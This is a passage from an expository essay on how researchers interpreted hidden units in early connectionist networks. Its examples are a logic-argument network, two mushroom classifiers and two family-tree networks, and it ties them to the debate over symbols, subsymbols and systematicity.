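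Band C shows a limit of the method. Definite features are shared by every pattern in a band, but patterns outside the band can have them too. Six of the twelve forms have a second premise about q and a conclusion about p, which are the two definite features of band C. These forms make up 288 arguments, but only 86 of them are in the band. Some other property of the input determines which of the 288 turn the unit fully on. It cannot be a constant input or a perfectly correlated pair, since the method would have listed it. Unit 8 does not have this problem, because each of its bands contains all the arguments that have the band's features.

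### A rule for modus ponens

The result that attracted most attention came from looking at all ten units together. Berkeley reports that all 48 valid modus ponens arguments in the set, which differ in their letters and negations, fell into the same combination of bands, with units 2, 7 and 8 in band B and the other seven in band A. Unit 8 is in band B for every IF...THEN argument, and band A is the uninformative band of unit 3.

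Berkeley and his colleagues then collected the input properties associated with this combination and compared them with the textbook rule, written in the same terms. "Sign" here means whether a letter is negated or not:

| Textbook rule | Network's "rule" |
|---|---|
| The connective is IF...THEN | The connective is IF...THEN |
| The first letter of premise 1 is the letter in premise 2 | Same |
| The second letter of premise 1 is the letter in the conclusion | Same |
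| The first letter of premise 1 and premise 2 have the same sign | Same |
| The second letter of premise 1 and the conclusion have the same sign | Absent |

Berkeley attributes the missing condition to the restricted training set, and the list of forms shows how. Two forms have the right connective and the right letters in the right places: valid modus ponens ("if p then q; p; so q") and invalid modus tollens ("if p then q; not p; so not q"). Both pairs of signs match in the first form and neither pair matches in the second, so checking one pair is enough to tell them apart. The second check would be needed for an argument such as "If A then B; A; therefore not B", but the training set contained none of the 48 arguments of this kind.

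If the "rule" fully describes what the network does, the network should accept all 48 new arguments as valid modus ponens. The fourteen inputs can encode these arguments without any change. The network might still reject some, because a new argument could push some hidden units into the gaps between their bands, which the analysis does not cover. Either result would help show whether the bands describe the network or only its responses to the 576 arguments.

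Berkeley considers the difference minor and describes the two rules as otherwise nearly identical. This is right for the training set but overstates their logical similarity, because a rule that accepts "If A then B; A; therefore not B" isn't modus ponens. The textbook rule also applies to premises of any complexity, as Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed, while the network has places for only four letters.

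Berkeley and his colleagues also recovered rules that do not appear in logic books. One of them, according to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, is that an argument with OR and no other notable features is a valid alternative syllogism. This is a default rule, in which the answer is "valid" unless something counts against it. For "or" arguments, then, the network seems to look for faults rather than check that the conclusion follows. Half of the "or" arguments in the set are invalid, so other hidden activity has to mark those as exceptions. Band B of unit 3, which responds to 12 of them, seems to do part of this.

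### Are the bands symbols?

Berkeley wanted an empirical answer to the question in his title, what a subsymbol is. He took the individual activations, the dots in the density plots, to be Smolensky's subsymbols. He then asked whether they are also symbols and found that the answer depends on the definition. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon had written in 1993, "We call patterns symbols when they can designate or denote." A dot in unit 8's plot denotes a connective, so it is a symbol by this definition. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau replied the same year that a symbol must also have "combinatorial power", and Berkeley accepted that the dots lack it.

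He concluded that if something like Vera and Simon's broad definition is right, the difference between symbols and subsymbols may be smaller than people had supposed, and the logic network makes a prima facie case that connectionist networks are symbolic systems. He did not try to settle which definition is better.

The conclusion depends mostly on the condition. By the broad definition, the "and" unit in the two-unit network of the first section is a symbol too, as is the NETtalk unit that responded only to vowels, and few connectionists would have denied that hidden units can denote things in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn disagreed with them about how representations combine, which the broad definition leaves out. Unit 8 is also a slightly odd example of a subsymbol, because in Smolensky's account many subsymbols together do the work of one symbol, whereas this unit acts as a symbol for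 the connective on its own. Piercey and Dawson later replied in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (1999) that such bands are rare in value-unit networks and that even this network does not combine them by symbolic operations.

The modus ponens result is a better place to look for classical constituents, but it does not seem to contain them. The combination of bands is the same for "If A then B; A; therefore B" as for "If C then D; C; therefore D". It shows that certain letters match but not which letters they are, so nobody could recover "A" from it. Exact positions within the bands might still differ from letter to letter, as the vectors for "boy" did in Elman's network, but the "rule" does not use those differences. A classical system that applies modus ponens finds the second part of the conditional and copies it out as the conclusion. This network does not have to do that, because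 its inputs already include the conclusion and it only has to classify the argument.

In 1994 Bechtel trained a network to produce the next line of a proof, a task closer to that of a classical system. Its input units represented the premises, the desired conclusion and all the steps so far. After training on 756 derivations, it got 767 of 936 steps right in derivations it had not seen, and 198 of 252 in proofs that followed new patterns. Bechtel and Abrahamsen compare the network to a person with the proof written out on paper, who has to recognise the next step but does not have to remember the earlier ones. So a network can produce conclusions too, though this one relies on symbols outside itself.

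### Whether the network is a mere implementation

In *PDP Networks Can Provide Models That Are Not Mere Implementations of Classical Theories*, Dawson, Medler and Berkeley (1997) concluded from this kind of analysis that the inside of a connectionist network can have "a very classical appearance". (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, another name for connectionism.) They also concluded that interpreting such a network can provide a theory of cognition that cannot be dismissed as a mere implementation in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

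The two claims are in tension, since the more classical a network looks, the easier it is to call it an implementation. The default rules could reconcile them. An implementation starts from an existing theory, but nobody gave this network a theory, and its default rule for OR was not in any theory of logic that it could have been implementing. Describing what the hidden units do therefore yields a new account of how a system might judge these arguments.

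In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley similarly argued that networks can be a source of ideas. Researchers are trained to prefer elegant solutions, but evolution builds on whatever already exists, so the solutions in real minds may be clumsy. Back-propagation doesn't favor elegance and settles on whichever input properties solve the problem. If every network that learns a task becomes sensitive to the same properties, psychologists could test whether people are too. Berkeley also suggested that the traditional rules of inference might be the only way to determine validity, but the default rules are already evidence against this, at least for a set as restricted as the 576 arguments.

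A defender of the classical view could fairly reply that once someone has written down the default rule, an ordinary program could follow it like any other rule. The theory would then be new but still symbolic, and the network would have been the means of finding it. McCloskey had left roughly this role open for networks, as aids to developing theories, and it is more useful than carrying out rules that people already know.

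To get beyond it, one would have to show that the network judges arguments in some way other than following the rules that describe it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen think it does. In their view, networks like this one approximate rules but are less brittle, and the uninterpreted bands may have helped its performance in ways that a few simple rules can't capture. They add that each hidden unit responds to several aspects of the input and several units respond to each aspect, so the network may implement rules without being a set of rules. The many-to-many pattern is well documented, but the suggestion about the uninterpreted bands is only a possibility. One could assess it by removing the units concerned and seeing which arguments the network then gets wrong.

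### Do the bands come from the bell curve?

Bechtel and Abrahamsen raised the more basic worry that the Gaussian activation function itself induced the bands. The evidence gives this considerable support. Dawson and Medler report that the 1995 study did not find banding to be typical of standard networks with sigmoid units. NETtalk and Elman's networks had sigmoid units, so we can infer little from the logic network's clear bands about what density plots of those networks would look like.

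Hidden unit 7 gives an idea of how the bell curve does this. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report bands at about 0.06, 0.54 and 0.99. The unit was at 0.99 for NOT BOTH with the second proposition positive, at 0.06 for NOT BOTH with the second proposition negated, and at 0.54 for all the IF...THEN and OR arguments. A value unit with μ at 0 can produce almost exactly these values from two inputs. Let the weight from input 4, which is on for IF...THEN and OR but off for NOT BOTH, be −0.5. Let the weight from the negation unit be 0.89, and add a constant of 0.05 to the sum. The table compares this value unit with a sigmoid unit that has the same weights:

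| Connective | Second proposition | Net input | Value unit | Sigmoid unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT BOTH | positive | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| NOT BOTH | negated | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| IF...THEN or OR | positive | −0.45 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| IF...THEN or OR | negated | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The middle band consists of two groups of arguments with quite different net inputs. They produce the same activity because they lie on opposite sides of the bell curve, at about the same distance from its peak. With the sigmoid unit, all four groups remain separate but are closer together, and a little variation from the other twelve inputs would blur them into one another. With these weights, the bell curve both sharpens the bands and determines how many there are.

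Sigmoid units can also have bands. The "or" unit in the first section has activities of 0.05, 0.95 and 1.00, which is three bands, or two if one ignores the smallest gap. When the inputs are all 0 or 1 and only a few of them have large weights, the net input of any unit falls into a small number of groups, and the activation function determines how visible they are. Berkeley and Gunay extended banding analysis to networks of sigmoid units in 2004. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, a page of Gunay's manual, describes plotting the net input instead of the activation, which the analyst can do with any activation function. This separates very different net inputs that a sigmoid squeezes into nearly the same activity near 0 or 1.

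The choice of plot can change the interpretation, however. The net inputs in the table form four bands, so a plot of them would suggest that the unit distinguishes negated from positive propositions for every connective. For IF...THEN and OR, though, the bell curve gives negated and positive propositions almost the same activation, and the output units receive only the activation. For a value unit, activation is therefore the better guide to what the rest of the network can use. The same reasoning applies to a sigmoid unit. In the "or" unit, groups with net inputs of 3 and 9 differ by only 0.05 in activation, which has little effect on the next layer unless the outgoing weight is large.

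## Two networks that classify mushrooms

Berkeley and his colleagues could compare the logic network's "rule" for modus ponens with a textbook, but they had no way to check independently which rule the network followed. In 2000 Dawson and several colleagues avoided this problem by using a different task, telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. They trained a network to give both the answers of a known procedure and the reasons for them, so they knew what an analysis of its hidden units ought to find. Dawson and Medler had already trained a smaller network on the answers alone.

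### The mushrooms and the five questions

Both networks learned from the same data set, which Jeff Schlimmer donated to other researchers in 1987. Its documentation, *Mushroom Database* (1987), gives the Audubon Society's field guide to North American mushrooms as the source of the records. The set has 8,124 descriptions of 21 features each, such as odour, gill size and habitat. They cover only 23 kinds of mushroom, because one species can grow in several habitats or have more than one odour, and each combination counts as a separate description. Of the descriptions, 4,208 are of edible mushrooms. The other 3,916 are of mushrooms that are poisonous or that the guide does not recommend because nobody knows whether they are safe. (Dawson and Medler call all of these poisonous.)

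A short procedure can sort all of them. Dawson (2013), in *Mind Body World*, gives one with five questions, which he and his colleagues obtained from ID3, a standard program that builds a tree of tests from labelled examples:

| Step | Question | Edible if | Poisonous if | Go on if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Odour? | almond or anise | creosote, fishy, foul, musty, pungent or spicy | none |
| 2 | Colour of the spore print? | black, brown, buff, chocolate, orange or yellow | green or purple | white |
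| 3 | Gill size? | broad | | narrow |
| 4 | Stalk surface above the ring? | fibrous | silky or scaly | smooth |
| 5 | Bruises? | no | yes | |

A mushroom with no odour, a white spore print, narrow gills and a smooth stalk reaches the fifth question and is classified as edible if it has no bruises. The procedure has nine endings, five edible and four poisonous. It is a classical theory of the task because it is a list of explicit tests on named features. It is correct for these 8,124 descriptions but should not be used on real mushrooms.

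### What the four hidden units respond to

Dawson and Medler trained a network with four hidden value units and one output value unit to give 1 for an edible mushroom and 0 for a poisonous one. They fixed μ, the net input at which a value unit responds most strongly, at 0 for every unit. After 108 passes through the data, the network classified every mushroom correctly. Dawson and Medler then did a banding analysis of its hidden units.

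| Hidden unit | Mushrooms that make it active |
|---|---|
| 0 | Certain edible mushrooms: some smell of almond or anise, others have no odour and pass all five questions |
| 1 | Poisonous mushrooms with a foul odour |
| 2 | Several groups, almost all with no bruises, free gills and one ring; some groups are edible and some are not |
| 3 | Poisonous mushrooms with a particular combination of features, including free gills, close gill spacing and a white veil |

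Unit 0 partly reproduces the five-question procedure. The odourless mushrooms in its band D are nearly identical to the mushrooms in band B, except that those in band B have bruises. The fifth and last question is about bruises, so the unit separates mushrooms that the procedure separates only at that step.

Unit 2 is much harder to name. Every mushroom in its band H has free, narrow gills, a tapering stalk and one ring. Those with bruises smell of almond or anise and have crowded gills, and those without bruises smell foul or musty and have gills that are close together but not crowded. The bruised ones are edible and the others are poisonous, according to the first question of the procedure. The mushrooms in the band therefore share many definite features, but being in the band does not determine whether a mushroom is edible.

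Taken together, the four units do determine it. All the edible mushrooms fall into four combinations of bands, with band A the one for little or no activity:

| Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Edible mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | 4,064 |
| C | A | H | A | 48 |
| D | A | J | A | 48 |
| D | A | K | A | 48 |

The first row holds 96.6% of the edible mushrooms, none of which activates any hidden unit. Dawson and Medler describe this as a default, in which the network classifies a mushroom as edible because it has found nothing poisonous about it. The logic network treated "or" arguments similarly, classifying them as valid unless something counted against them.

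The other 144 edible mushrooms activate unit 2, which also responds to poisonous ones. Dawson and Medler explain that the network combines units 0 and 2 with an AND, classifying a mushroom as edible if it falls in the high bands of both. In band K of unit 2, for example, the edible mushrooms smell of almond or anise and the poisonous ones smell foul or musty. Only the edible ones are also in band D of unit 0. Identifying a class by the overlap between broadly responding units is a simple case of coarse coding.

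The procedure and the network therefore reach the same answers in different ways. The procedure checks up to five features in a fixed order and accepts a mushroom only on positive grounds. The network processes all 21 features at once and accepts most mushrooms because no hidden unit responds to them. Its bands also have definite features that the procedure never uses, such as gill attachment and the number of rings. This is weaker evidence that the network uses those features, because a feature that hardly varies in the data set will be a definite feature of almost any band.

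### Where the default comes from

Much of this strategy follows from how Dawson and Medler set up the output unit. If all four hidden units are silent, the output unit's net input is 0. This equals its μ, so it gives its maximum activity of 1, which they had chosen to mean "edible". The network had this default before training began. If they had used 1 for "poisonous", a silent hidden layer would have meant "poisonous", and the network would probably have had to learn what edible mushrooms have in common.

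The same curve explains the AND, which otherwise looks unnecessary. Bands C and D of unit 0 contain only edible mushrooms, so it is not obvious why the network needs unit 2 to recognise them. Suppose that the weight from unit 0 to the output is −1.5 and the weight from unit 2 is 1.5, and that each unit is either fully on or off:

| Unit 0 | Unit 2 | Net input to the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
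| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Activity in unit 2 pushes the net input away from 0, and activity in unit 0 brings it back. Either unit active alone would push the output towards "poisonous". On this account, the mushroom is edible when the two units balance, with both inactive or both active, which is the reverse of "exclusive or". The real weights may be different, but the bands fit this account if their letters run from low to high activity, as in the logic network. Unit 0's lower band C then goes with unit 2's lower band H, and unit 0's higher band D goes with unit 2's higher bands J and K.

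The label "detects edible mushrooms" is therefore accurate for the inputs that activate unit 0 and misleading about its effect on the output.

### Teaching a network the reasons

In ordinary training, a network is given only the right answer for each example. Often the modeller also knows why that answer is right, and extra output learning adds this information as further outputs that the network must learn to produce. Yu and Simmons (1990), in *Extra output biased learning*, proposed it as a way to train networks faster and make them generalise better, since the extra outputs rule out some of the functions that would otherwise fit the examples. They noted that a user can remove the extra output units after training. Caruana and de Sa showed that some features are more useful as extra outputs than as inputs, because the network then learns how the other inputs relate to them.

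Dawson and his colleagues used the method to put a known theory into a network. Their second network had 21 input units, five hidden value units and ten output value units. One output unit classified the mushroom as edible or poisonous. Each of the other nine stood for one ending of the five-question procedure, such as "edible at step 3", and the network had to turn on the one that applied. Training took 8,699 passes through the data, about 80 times as many as the four-unit network needed, though the second network had much more to learn.

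The extra outputs affect the hidden layer because back-propagation sends error to the hidden units from all ten outputs. A network trained only on the answer can give the same hidden vector to a mushroom that is edible at step 1 and one that is edible at step 3, and the four-unit network gave most edible mushrooms nearly the same vector. A network also trained to output the reason must give these two mushrooms different hidden vectors, because identical vectors would produce identical reasons.

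To see whether the network now contained the procedure, Dawson and his colleagues rewrote the procedure as nine production rules, each with a condition and an action. A production system, one of the standard classical models of thinking, consists of many such rules that check their conditions in parallel. The ending "edible at step 3" becomes "if there is no odour and the spore print is white and the gills are broad, then the mushroom is edible". Each rule lists everything that must be true at its ending, so the rules can be applied in any order.

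They then recorded the five hidden activations for every mushroom and grouped these vectors with k-means, as Schellhammer and colleagues did with their sentence network. Dawson and his colleagues used 12 clusters, the smallest number at which all the vectors in any one cluster produced the same output response. Each cluster corresponded to exactly one production. Six productions had one cluster each, and the other three ("edible" at steps 1, 4 and 5) had two each.

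Dawson calls this an "amazing relationship" and an exact translation of a classical algorithm into a network, but some of it follows from the method. If "the same output response" covers all ten output units, then no cluster can contain mushrooms with different reasons, and since the network had learned every reason correctly, each cluster had to match a single production. The method did not guarantee so few clusters. The vectors for one ending could have been scattered over dozens of regions of the hidden space, as the vectors for one grammar node sometimes were in Servan-Schreiber's larger networks. Twelve clusters were enough for nine endings, which shows that the hidden layer is organised compactly by reason.

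The stronger evidence comes from a control network, which Dawson and his colleagues trained on the same mushrooms without the extra outputs. When they interpreted this network, they found a different algorithm. So not every network trained on this data learns the five-question procedure, and the analysts did not find it in every network they examined.

### What the comparison establishes

Neither the logic network nor Elman's networks had such a control. When an analyst finds a rule in a network whose workings are unknown, the rule may come from the network, from regularities in the data or from the analyst's expectations. Inserting a known procedure partly separates these possibilities, because the analysis should find it only in the network that learned it. Some current tests of interpretability methods also use networks whose workings are already known.

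The two networks also show that networks can give the same answers while working differently inside. Detaching the nine extra output units, as Yu and Simmons suggested, does not change the remaining output, because output units have no connections to one another. The network then takes a mushroom's features and answers "edible" or "poisonous", just like the network trained without reasons. The two agree on all 8,124 descriptions but differ in how their hidden units sort them. A psychologist who saw only the answers could not tell which network was the better model of a person using the five questions.

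It is less clear that the second network contains the procedure in the sense that matters to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Dawson thinks the result strongly supports Vera and Simon's view that production systems can describe networks, but he adds that one case cannot establish it and that it is an open question whether every classical theory can be translated this way. Seven of the nine productions share the condition "no odour", and in a production system the same symbol would appear in each of those conditions. The cluster analysis matches whole hidden vectors to whole productions, and does not show that the clusters for those seven productions share any part that stands for "no odour". A network state can have the same effect on the output as a production without having the production's parts.

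In the procedure, the answer follows from the ending that the mushroom reaches. But the network computes its answer and its reason in parallel from the same five hidden units, and the unit for the reason has no effect on the unit for the answer. One could test how closely the two are linked by gradually changing one hidden unit's activity until the answer switches from "edible" to "poisonous". If the hidden layer works like the procedure, the reason should switch to one of the four poisonous endings at about the same point.

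The four-unit network could be tested just as simply, by holding unit 2 at 0 for the 144 edible mushrooms that activate it and leaving unit 0 unchanged. If the two units work by balancing each other, the network should then classify these mushrooms as poisonous. If unit 0 instead works as an independent sign that a mushroom is edible, the classifications should not change.

Both networks learned from the whole data set, so their perfect scores don't show how well they would classify new mushrooms. For comparison, Schlimmer's own learning program, STAGGER, levelled off at 95% accuracy after 1,000 examples. Dawson warns that networks with more hidden units than they need tend to develop specialised detectors and may transfer poorly to new cases, which is one reason to look for the smallest network that can learn a task. Leaving whole species out of training would be a harder test than setting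 aside a random tenth of the descriptions, because most of that tenth would have close relatives from the same species in the training set.

That test could also distinguish the two kinds of solution. The five-question procedure rejects any mushroom with a fishy odour, whatever its other features. The four-unit network classifies a mushroom as edible if all its hidden units are inactive, and a value unit with μ at 0 has an activity above 0.1 only when its net input is within about 0.86 of 0. The network would therefore classify an unfamiliar poisonous mushroom as edible if all four net inputs fell outside this range.

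## The family-tree network, analysed in 1986 and again in 1999

Researchers could check the mushroom networks against an existing written procedure. Family trees allow a similar check, because anyone can draw the tree and see which distinctions a network needs. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a sigmoid network on two small trees. In 1999, Piercey and Dawson trained value units on a larger version of the task and used the result to dispute Berkeley's suggestion that the bands of the logic network might be symbols.

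### Two trees of the same shape

Each of Hinton's two trees has 12 people in three generations. In the English one, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Margaret and Charles marry into the family. Each of these people has a counterpart in the Italian tree; James's, for example, is Marco.

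Twelve relationship words, from "father" to "niece", yield 104 facts about the two trees. The network receives a person and a relationship and has to turn on the output unit for the right answer, or both units if there are two answers, as with Colin's aunts. Each person has a separate input unit, so the input contains nothing about age, sex or nationality, and Colin's code is no more like Charlotte's than like Marco's.

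The 24 person units connect to a layer of only six units, so the network cannot give each person a separate unit in that layer. The 12 relationship units connect to another layer of six. Activity then passes through 12 central units and a further layer of six to the 24 output units.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts. It learned them in 573 passes, but he also ran a version for 1,500 passes in which he shrank each weight by 0.2% after every update to make the weights easier to interpret. With this shrinking, a weight that does nothing to reduce the error halves about every 350 passes and ends at about 5% of its original size. A useful weight settles at the size where learning increases it as fast as the shrinking reduces it, so a weight's final size indicates how useful it is.

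### What the person units coded

Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so a coding unit's response to Colin, for example, depends on a single weight, the one from Colin's input unit (apart from any fixed bias). A diagram of the 24 weights into a coding unit therefore shows its response to all 24 people. Most hidden layers do not allow this, and it meant Hinton could do without the clustering that Sejnowski and Rosenberg needed a year later.

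Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and unit 6 encoded their branch of the family, though no training fact mentions generations or branches. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so James and Marco had very similar activation vectors, and what the network learned about one tree tended to carry over to the other.

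None of the six units coded sex, the first property most people would look for. Hinton explains that every relationship word in his list already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question is redundant. One of the six relationship units predicted only the sex of the answer. If the list had included "spouse", coding the sex of the person in the question would have been useful too. The hidden layer reflects both the families and the questions Hinton chose to ask.

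A feature such as generation is useful because it supports what Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, a central unit could come on when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, as "husband" does in these conventional families, and then push the output towards old people. Such a unit helps with many facts and would give sensible guesses about a newcomer whose age the network had learned. Hinton showed the weights into the coding layers but no analysis of the central units, so micro-inferences are his explanation of how the network works rather than an observation.

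He also proposed listing the people for whom a unit is active, rather than labelling the unit, to avoid "awkward questions" about whether a network understands what "old" means. Each unit then divides the people into two groups, and a set of units is good if its divisions help to express the regularities of the domain.

The network represents Colin as a pattern over the six person units when the question is about him, and as a pattern over a different group of six units when he is the answer. Hinton saw that this looks like a flaw, since it is not obvious what makes both patterns represent Colin. A program would use the same symbol in both places. He answered that retrieval often needs the combination of a person and a role. For example, someone trying to recall the events in which John was the agent does not want every event involving John. He thought a separate mechanism could translate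 between such patterns and one standard pattern for each person, but this network does not have one.

### The four facts left out

Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four remaining facts. One network got all four right and the other got three. He counted an answer as right if the correct output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5, a looser standard than the 0.8 and 0.2 he had used in training.

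Simple association could not have produced the network's correct answers to the test questions, because the person in each question had never appeared with the correct answer during training and had appeared with other people, so the direct correlation between the two was negative. In all four test cases shown, the network also slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other tree, as one would expect if the two trees shared most of their code.

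Four test facts are very few, and the network had been trained on 100 closely related ones. Hinton pointed out that there was no general theory of how a set of examples ought to generalise, so "correct" here means that the network agreed with the structure people see in a family. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton later reported a method that generalised better on family relationships than any previously published.

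### Six families and six hidden units

Piercey and Dawson used six families with the same tree, which makes 6 × 52 = 312 questions. Their network had 21 inputs, one hidden layer of six value units, and nine output value units. Twelve of the inputs stand for the relationships, as in Hinton's network. The other nine code the person, and the outputs use the same nine-part code for the answer:

- three units for the family (001 for family 1, up to 110 for family 6);
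- one for sex, which is on for males;
- two for the generation (01, 10 or 11);
- three that tell apart people of the same sex and generation, with one unit for each position.

This code already includes family, sex and generation, which are much of what Hinton's network had to learn, so it is unsurprising that the hidden units respond to them. The interesting question is what each of the six units contributes.

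After 2,734 passes every output was within 0.1 of its target on all 312 questions. Piercey and Dawson trained on the whole set, so there was no test on new facts. Their banding analysis found that units 0 and 4 respond only to the family:

| Family | Code | Band of unit 0 | Band of unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | B | B |
| 2 | 010 | C | A |
| 3 | 011 | A | A |
| 4 | 100 | F | A |
| 5 | 101 | D | D |
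| 6 | 110 | E | C |

The relatives in a question always belong to the same family, so the network only has to copy the family code from input to output. Units 0 and 4 compress the code's three numbers into two, and the output units expand them again. The other four hidden units handle positions in the tree regardless of family, so what they learn applies to all six families.

### Finding Victoria's father

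Those four units are harder to understand, because their bands correspond to groups of questions and not to people. Piercey and Dawson explained them as coarse coding, which the four-unit mushroom network used in a simple form. If one detector responds to anything between 0 and 6 cm along a ruler and another responds between 4 and 10 cm, neither gives a precise position, but when both are on, the object must be between 4 and 6 cm. Perceptual systems can use this kind of overlap to be much more accurate than any of their parts.

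Their example is a question about the father of the female person 2 in generation 2, who is Victoria in the English tree. It falls into these bands:

| Hidden unit | Band | Questions in band | What the band contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 156 | Questions about neither aunts nor uncles |
| 2 | B | 12 | The mother or father of the female person 2 in generation 2 |
| 3 | D | 36 | The wife or husband of a person 2 in generation 1; the father or mother of a person 2 in generation 2 |
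| 5 | A | 156 | Every question with a male answer |

Piercey and Dawson describe the numbers as counts of individuals, but the six trees have only 72 people, so the numbers must be counts of questions. No single band gives the answer. Within one tree, band B of unit 2 leaves both of Victoria's parents as possible answers, band D of unit 3 leaves all four grandparents, and band A of unit 5 leaves every man. Only Christopher, the male person 1 in generation 1, fits all four bands.

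For the question of who Victoria's mother is, units 1, 2 and 3 stay in the same bands, but unit 5 moves from band A to band H, which contains questions about the mother of either person 2 in generation 2. (The published table lists generation 1, but those people have no parents in the tree, and the 12 questions in the band fit generation 2.) Penelope is now the only person who fits.

The example is less spread out across the units than it looks, because units 2 and 5 are enough to determine the answer. One narrows the choice to two parents, and the other picks the man or the woman. An observer doesn't need the broad bands of units 1 and 3 for this question, but they probably matter more for others, since 240 of the 312 questions fall in a band of unit 2 that has no definite features.

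The output units sum weighted activities, as any value unit does, rather than intersecting sets of people, and the training criterion limits what those weights can be. An output counted as on if its activity was at least 0.9, which requires a net input within 0.18 of the peak. It counted as off if its activity was 0.1 or less, which requires a net input at least 0.86 from the peak.

The codes for Christopher and Penelope differ only in the sex unit. If each band is treated as a single level of activity, moving from band A to band H must shift the sex output's net input by at least 0.67 to turn that output off, but can shift the net inputs of the two position and generation outputs that stay on by no more than 0.37. Unit 5's weight to the sex output must therefore be at least about 1.8 times its weight to either of those two. Both these outgoing weights and the contents of its bands make "male"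 and "female" good labels for unit 5.

### The reply to Berkeley

Berkeley had counted the dots in the density plots as symbols on Vera and Simon's broad definition. Piercey and Dawson objected that this definition covers only what a symbol represents, not what a system does with it. Symbolic operations join symbols into strings and break strings into their constituents. The kinship network instead combines activities numerically, even those of the family units, whose bands can be labelled as clearly as those of the connective detector. Piercey and Dawson concluded that value units are an excellent example of Smolensky's subsymbolic level.

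The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Berkeley had not committed himself to the broad definition, and Piercey and Dawson gave a reason to reject it. Dawson's emphasis had also shifted. Two years earlier, he and Berkeley had stressed how classical such networks can look inside.

Numerical pooling is weak evidence against symbols, because every connectionist network pools activities numerically, even one that implemented a classical system. The question is whether some larger part of the hidden state behaves like a constituent.

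The family code comes closer to this than anything in the logic network's modus ponens rule. The same pair of bands in units 0 and 4 is present in every question about family 5, whichever person it concerns, and always produces 101 in the first three outputs. Moving that pair into the hidden state for a question about family 1 ought to give the person in the same position in family 5, but Piercey and Dawson did not try this. Success would not show much combinatorial power, because the designers had already given the family its own slot in the input and the output, and the network only has to copy it. But it would make this part of the network a poor illustration of the difference between symbols and subsymbols.

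### What a band means to the output units

Dawson and Piercey returned to the dispute in 2001 with two networks, including Berkeley's logic network. They added that a band can designate one thing for an outside observer and something quite different for the network's output units.

In the kinship network, the activity of unit 0 identifies the family, because each of the six families has its own band. But the output units cannot produce the correct family code from unit 0 without unit 4. The second of the three family outputs must be on for families 2, 3 and 6. If the bands are lettered from low to high activity, as in the logic network, their order is family 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 4, so this output must go on, off, on, off, on, off as unit 0 becomes more active. A bell-curve unit driven by unit 0 alone can be on over only one continuous range, so it cannot follow this pattern, whatever its weight.

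Piercey and Dawson made a related claim that, if unit 0 were removed, unit 4 alone would not produce the right family code for a question about family 5, even though one of its bands means "family 5". They did not report testing this. The claim is likely but not certain to hold for family 5, since it depends on how much unit 0 contributes to each output's net input.

Families 2, 3 and 4 would have made a better example. All three fall in band A of unit 4, where the unit's activity is about zero, and the activity of the other four hidden units does not depend on the family. Without unit 0, the output units would receive the same information about all three families and could give the right code for at most one. This shows that units 0 and 4 code the family together, but not that the processing is non-symbolic, because a program that stored a family name in two halves would also fail if it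 lost one of them.

In their 2001 paper, Dawson and Piercey reported lesioning studies, which damage a trained network to see what goes wrong, and took the results as evidence that Berkeley's conclusion was premature. Berkeley repeated the studies and replied in 2006 that the effects came from the threshold function Dawson and Piercey had used. The significant effects disappeared with a function much closer to that of the original studies.

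If damage lowers an output from 0.95 to 0.80, the network fails by the threshold that Piercey and Dawson used in training but succeeds by the one that Hinton used for his four test facts. A lesion result therefore can't support either side without the raw activities, or at least results at several thresholds. The prediction about families 2, 3 and 4 does not have this weakness, because no threshold can turn one set of output activities into three different codes.

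## Did the findings support or undermine classical structure?

Berkeley, Piercey and Dawson disagreed about whether particular bands should be called symbols. The wider debate of 1988 to 2000 was about whether any network could explain thinking without classical constituents. In much of this debate, philosophers argued about what networks could do in principle, but several of their claims have consequences that can be checked against the six networks.

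### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn rested much of their case on systematicity. With the emphasis on laws that Fodor and Brian McLaughlin gave it in 1990, the argument has five steps:

1. Thinking is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This is a law about minds and not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain why it holds.
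3. Classical constituents explain it. Both thoughts consist of the same symbols, put together by the same rules, so a system that can build one can build the other.
4. Without constituents, each thought is a separate state, and a network could have one of the states and lack the other.
5. A network therefore either has classical constituents, and only implements a classical theory, or leaves systematicity unexplained.

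Mark Rowlands, in *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), called the choice in the last step a "potentially devastating dilemma".

Two of the six cases come close to testing systematicity. After Bechtel and Abrahamsen's logic network had learned 192 arguments, it was tested on another 192 of the same twelve forms and got 53 wrong. A classical program that can apply modus ponens to "If A then B" can apply it to "If C then D" without further training. Hinton's family-tree network has one pattern for Colin when the question is about him and a separately learned pattern when he is the answer. Learning that Colin's mother is Victoria therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will name Colin as Victoria's son. Together, Hinton's two trained networks got seven of eight test answers right, which is a good result, but a law of systematicity would require all eight.

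How much these errors matter depends on how well people do, and the students whose mistakes prompted the logic network were not reliable either. But a student who misjudges "If C then D; C; therefore D" can still understand it, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's law concerns which thoughts a person can have, not how accurately the person reasons. When a network outputs only "valid" or "invalid", we can't tell whether it failed to represent the argument or represented it and misjudged it.

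### An argument that proves too much

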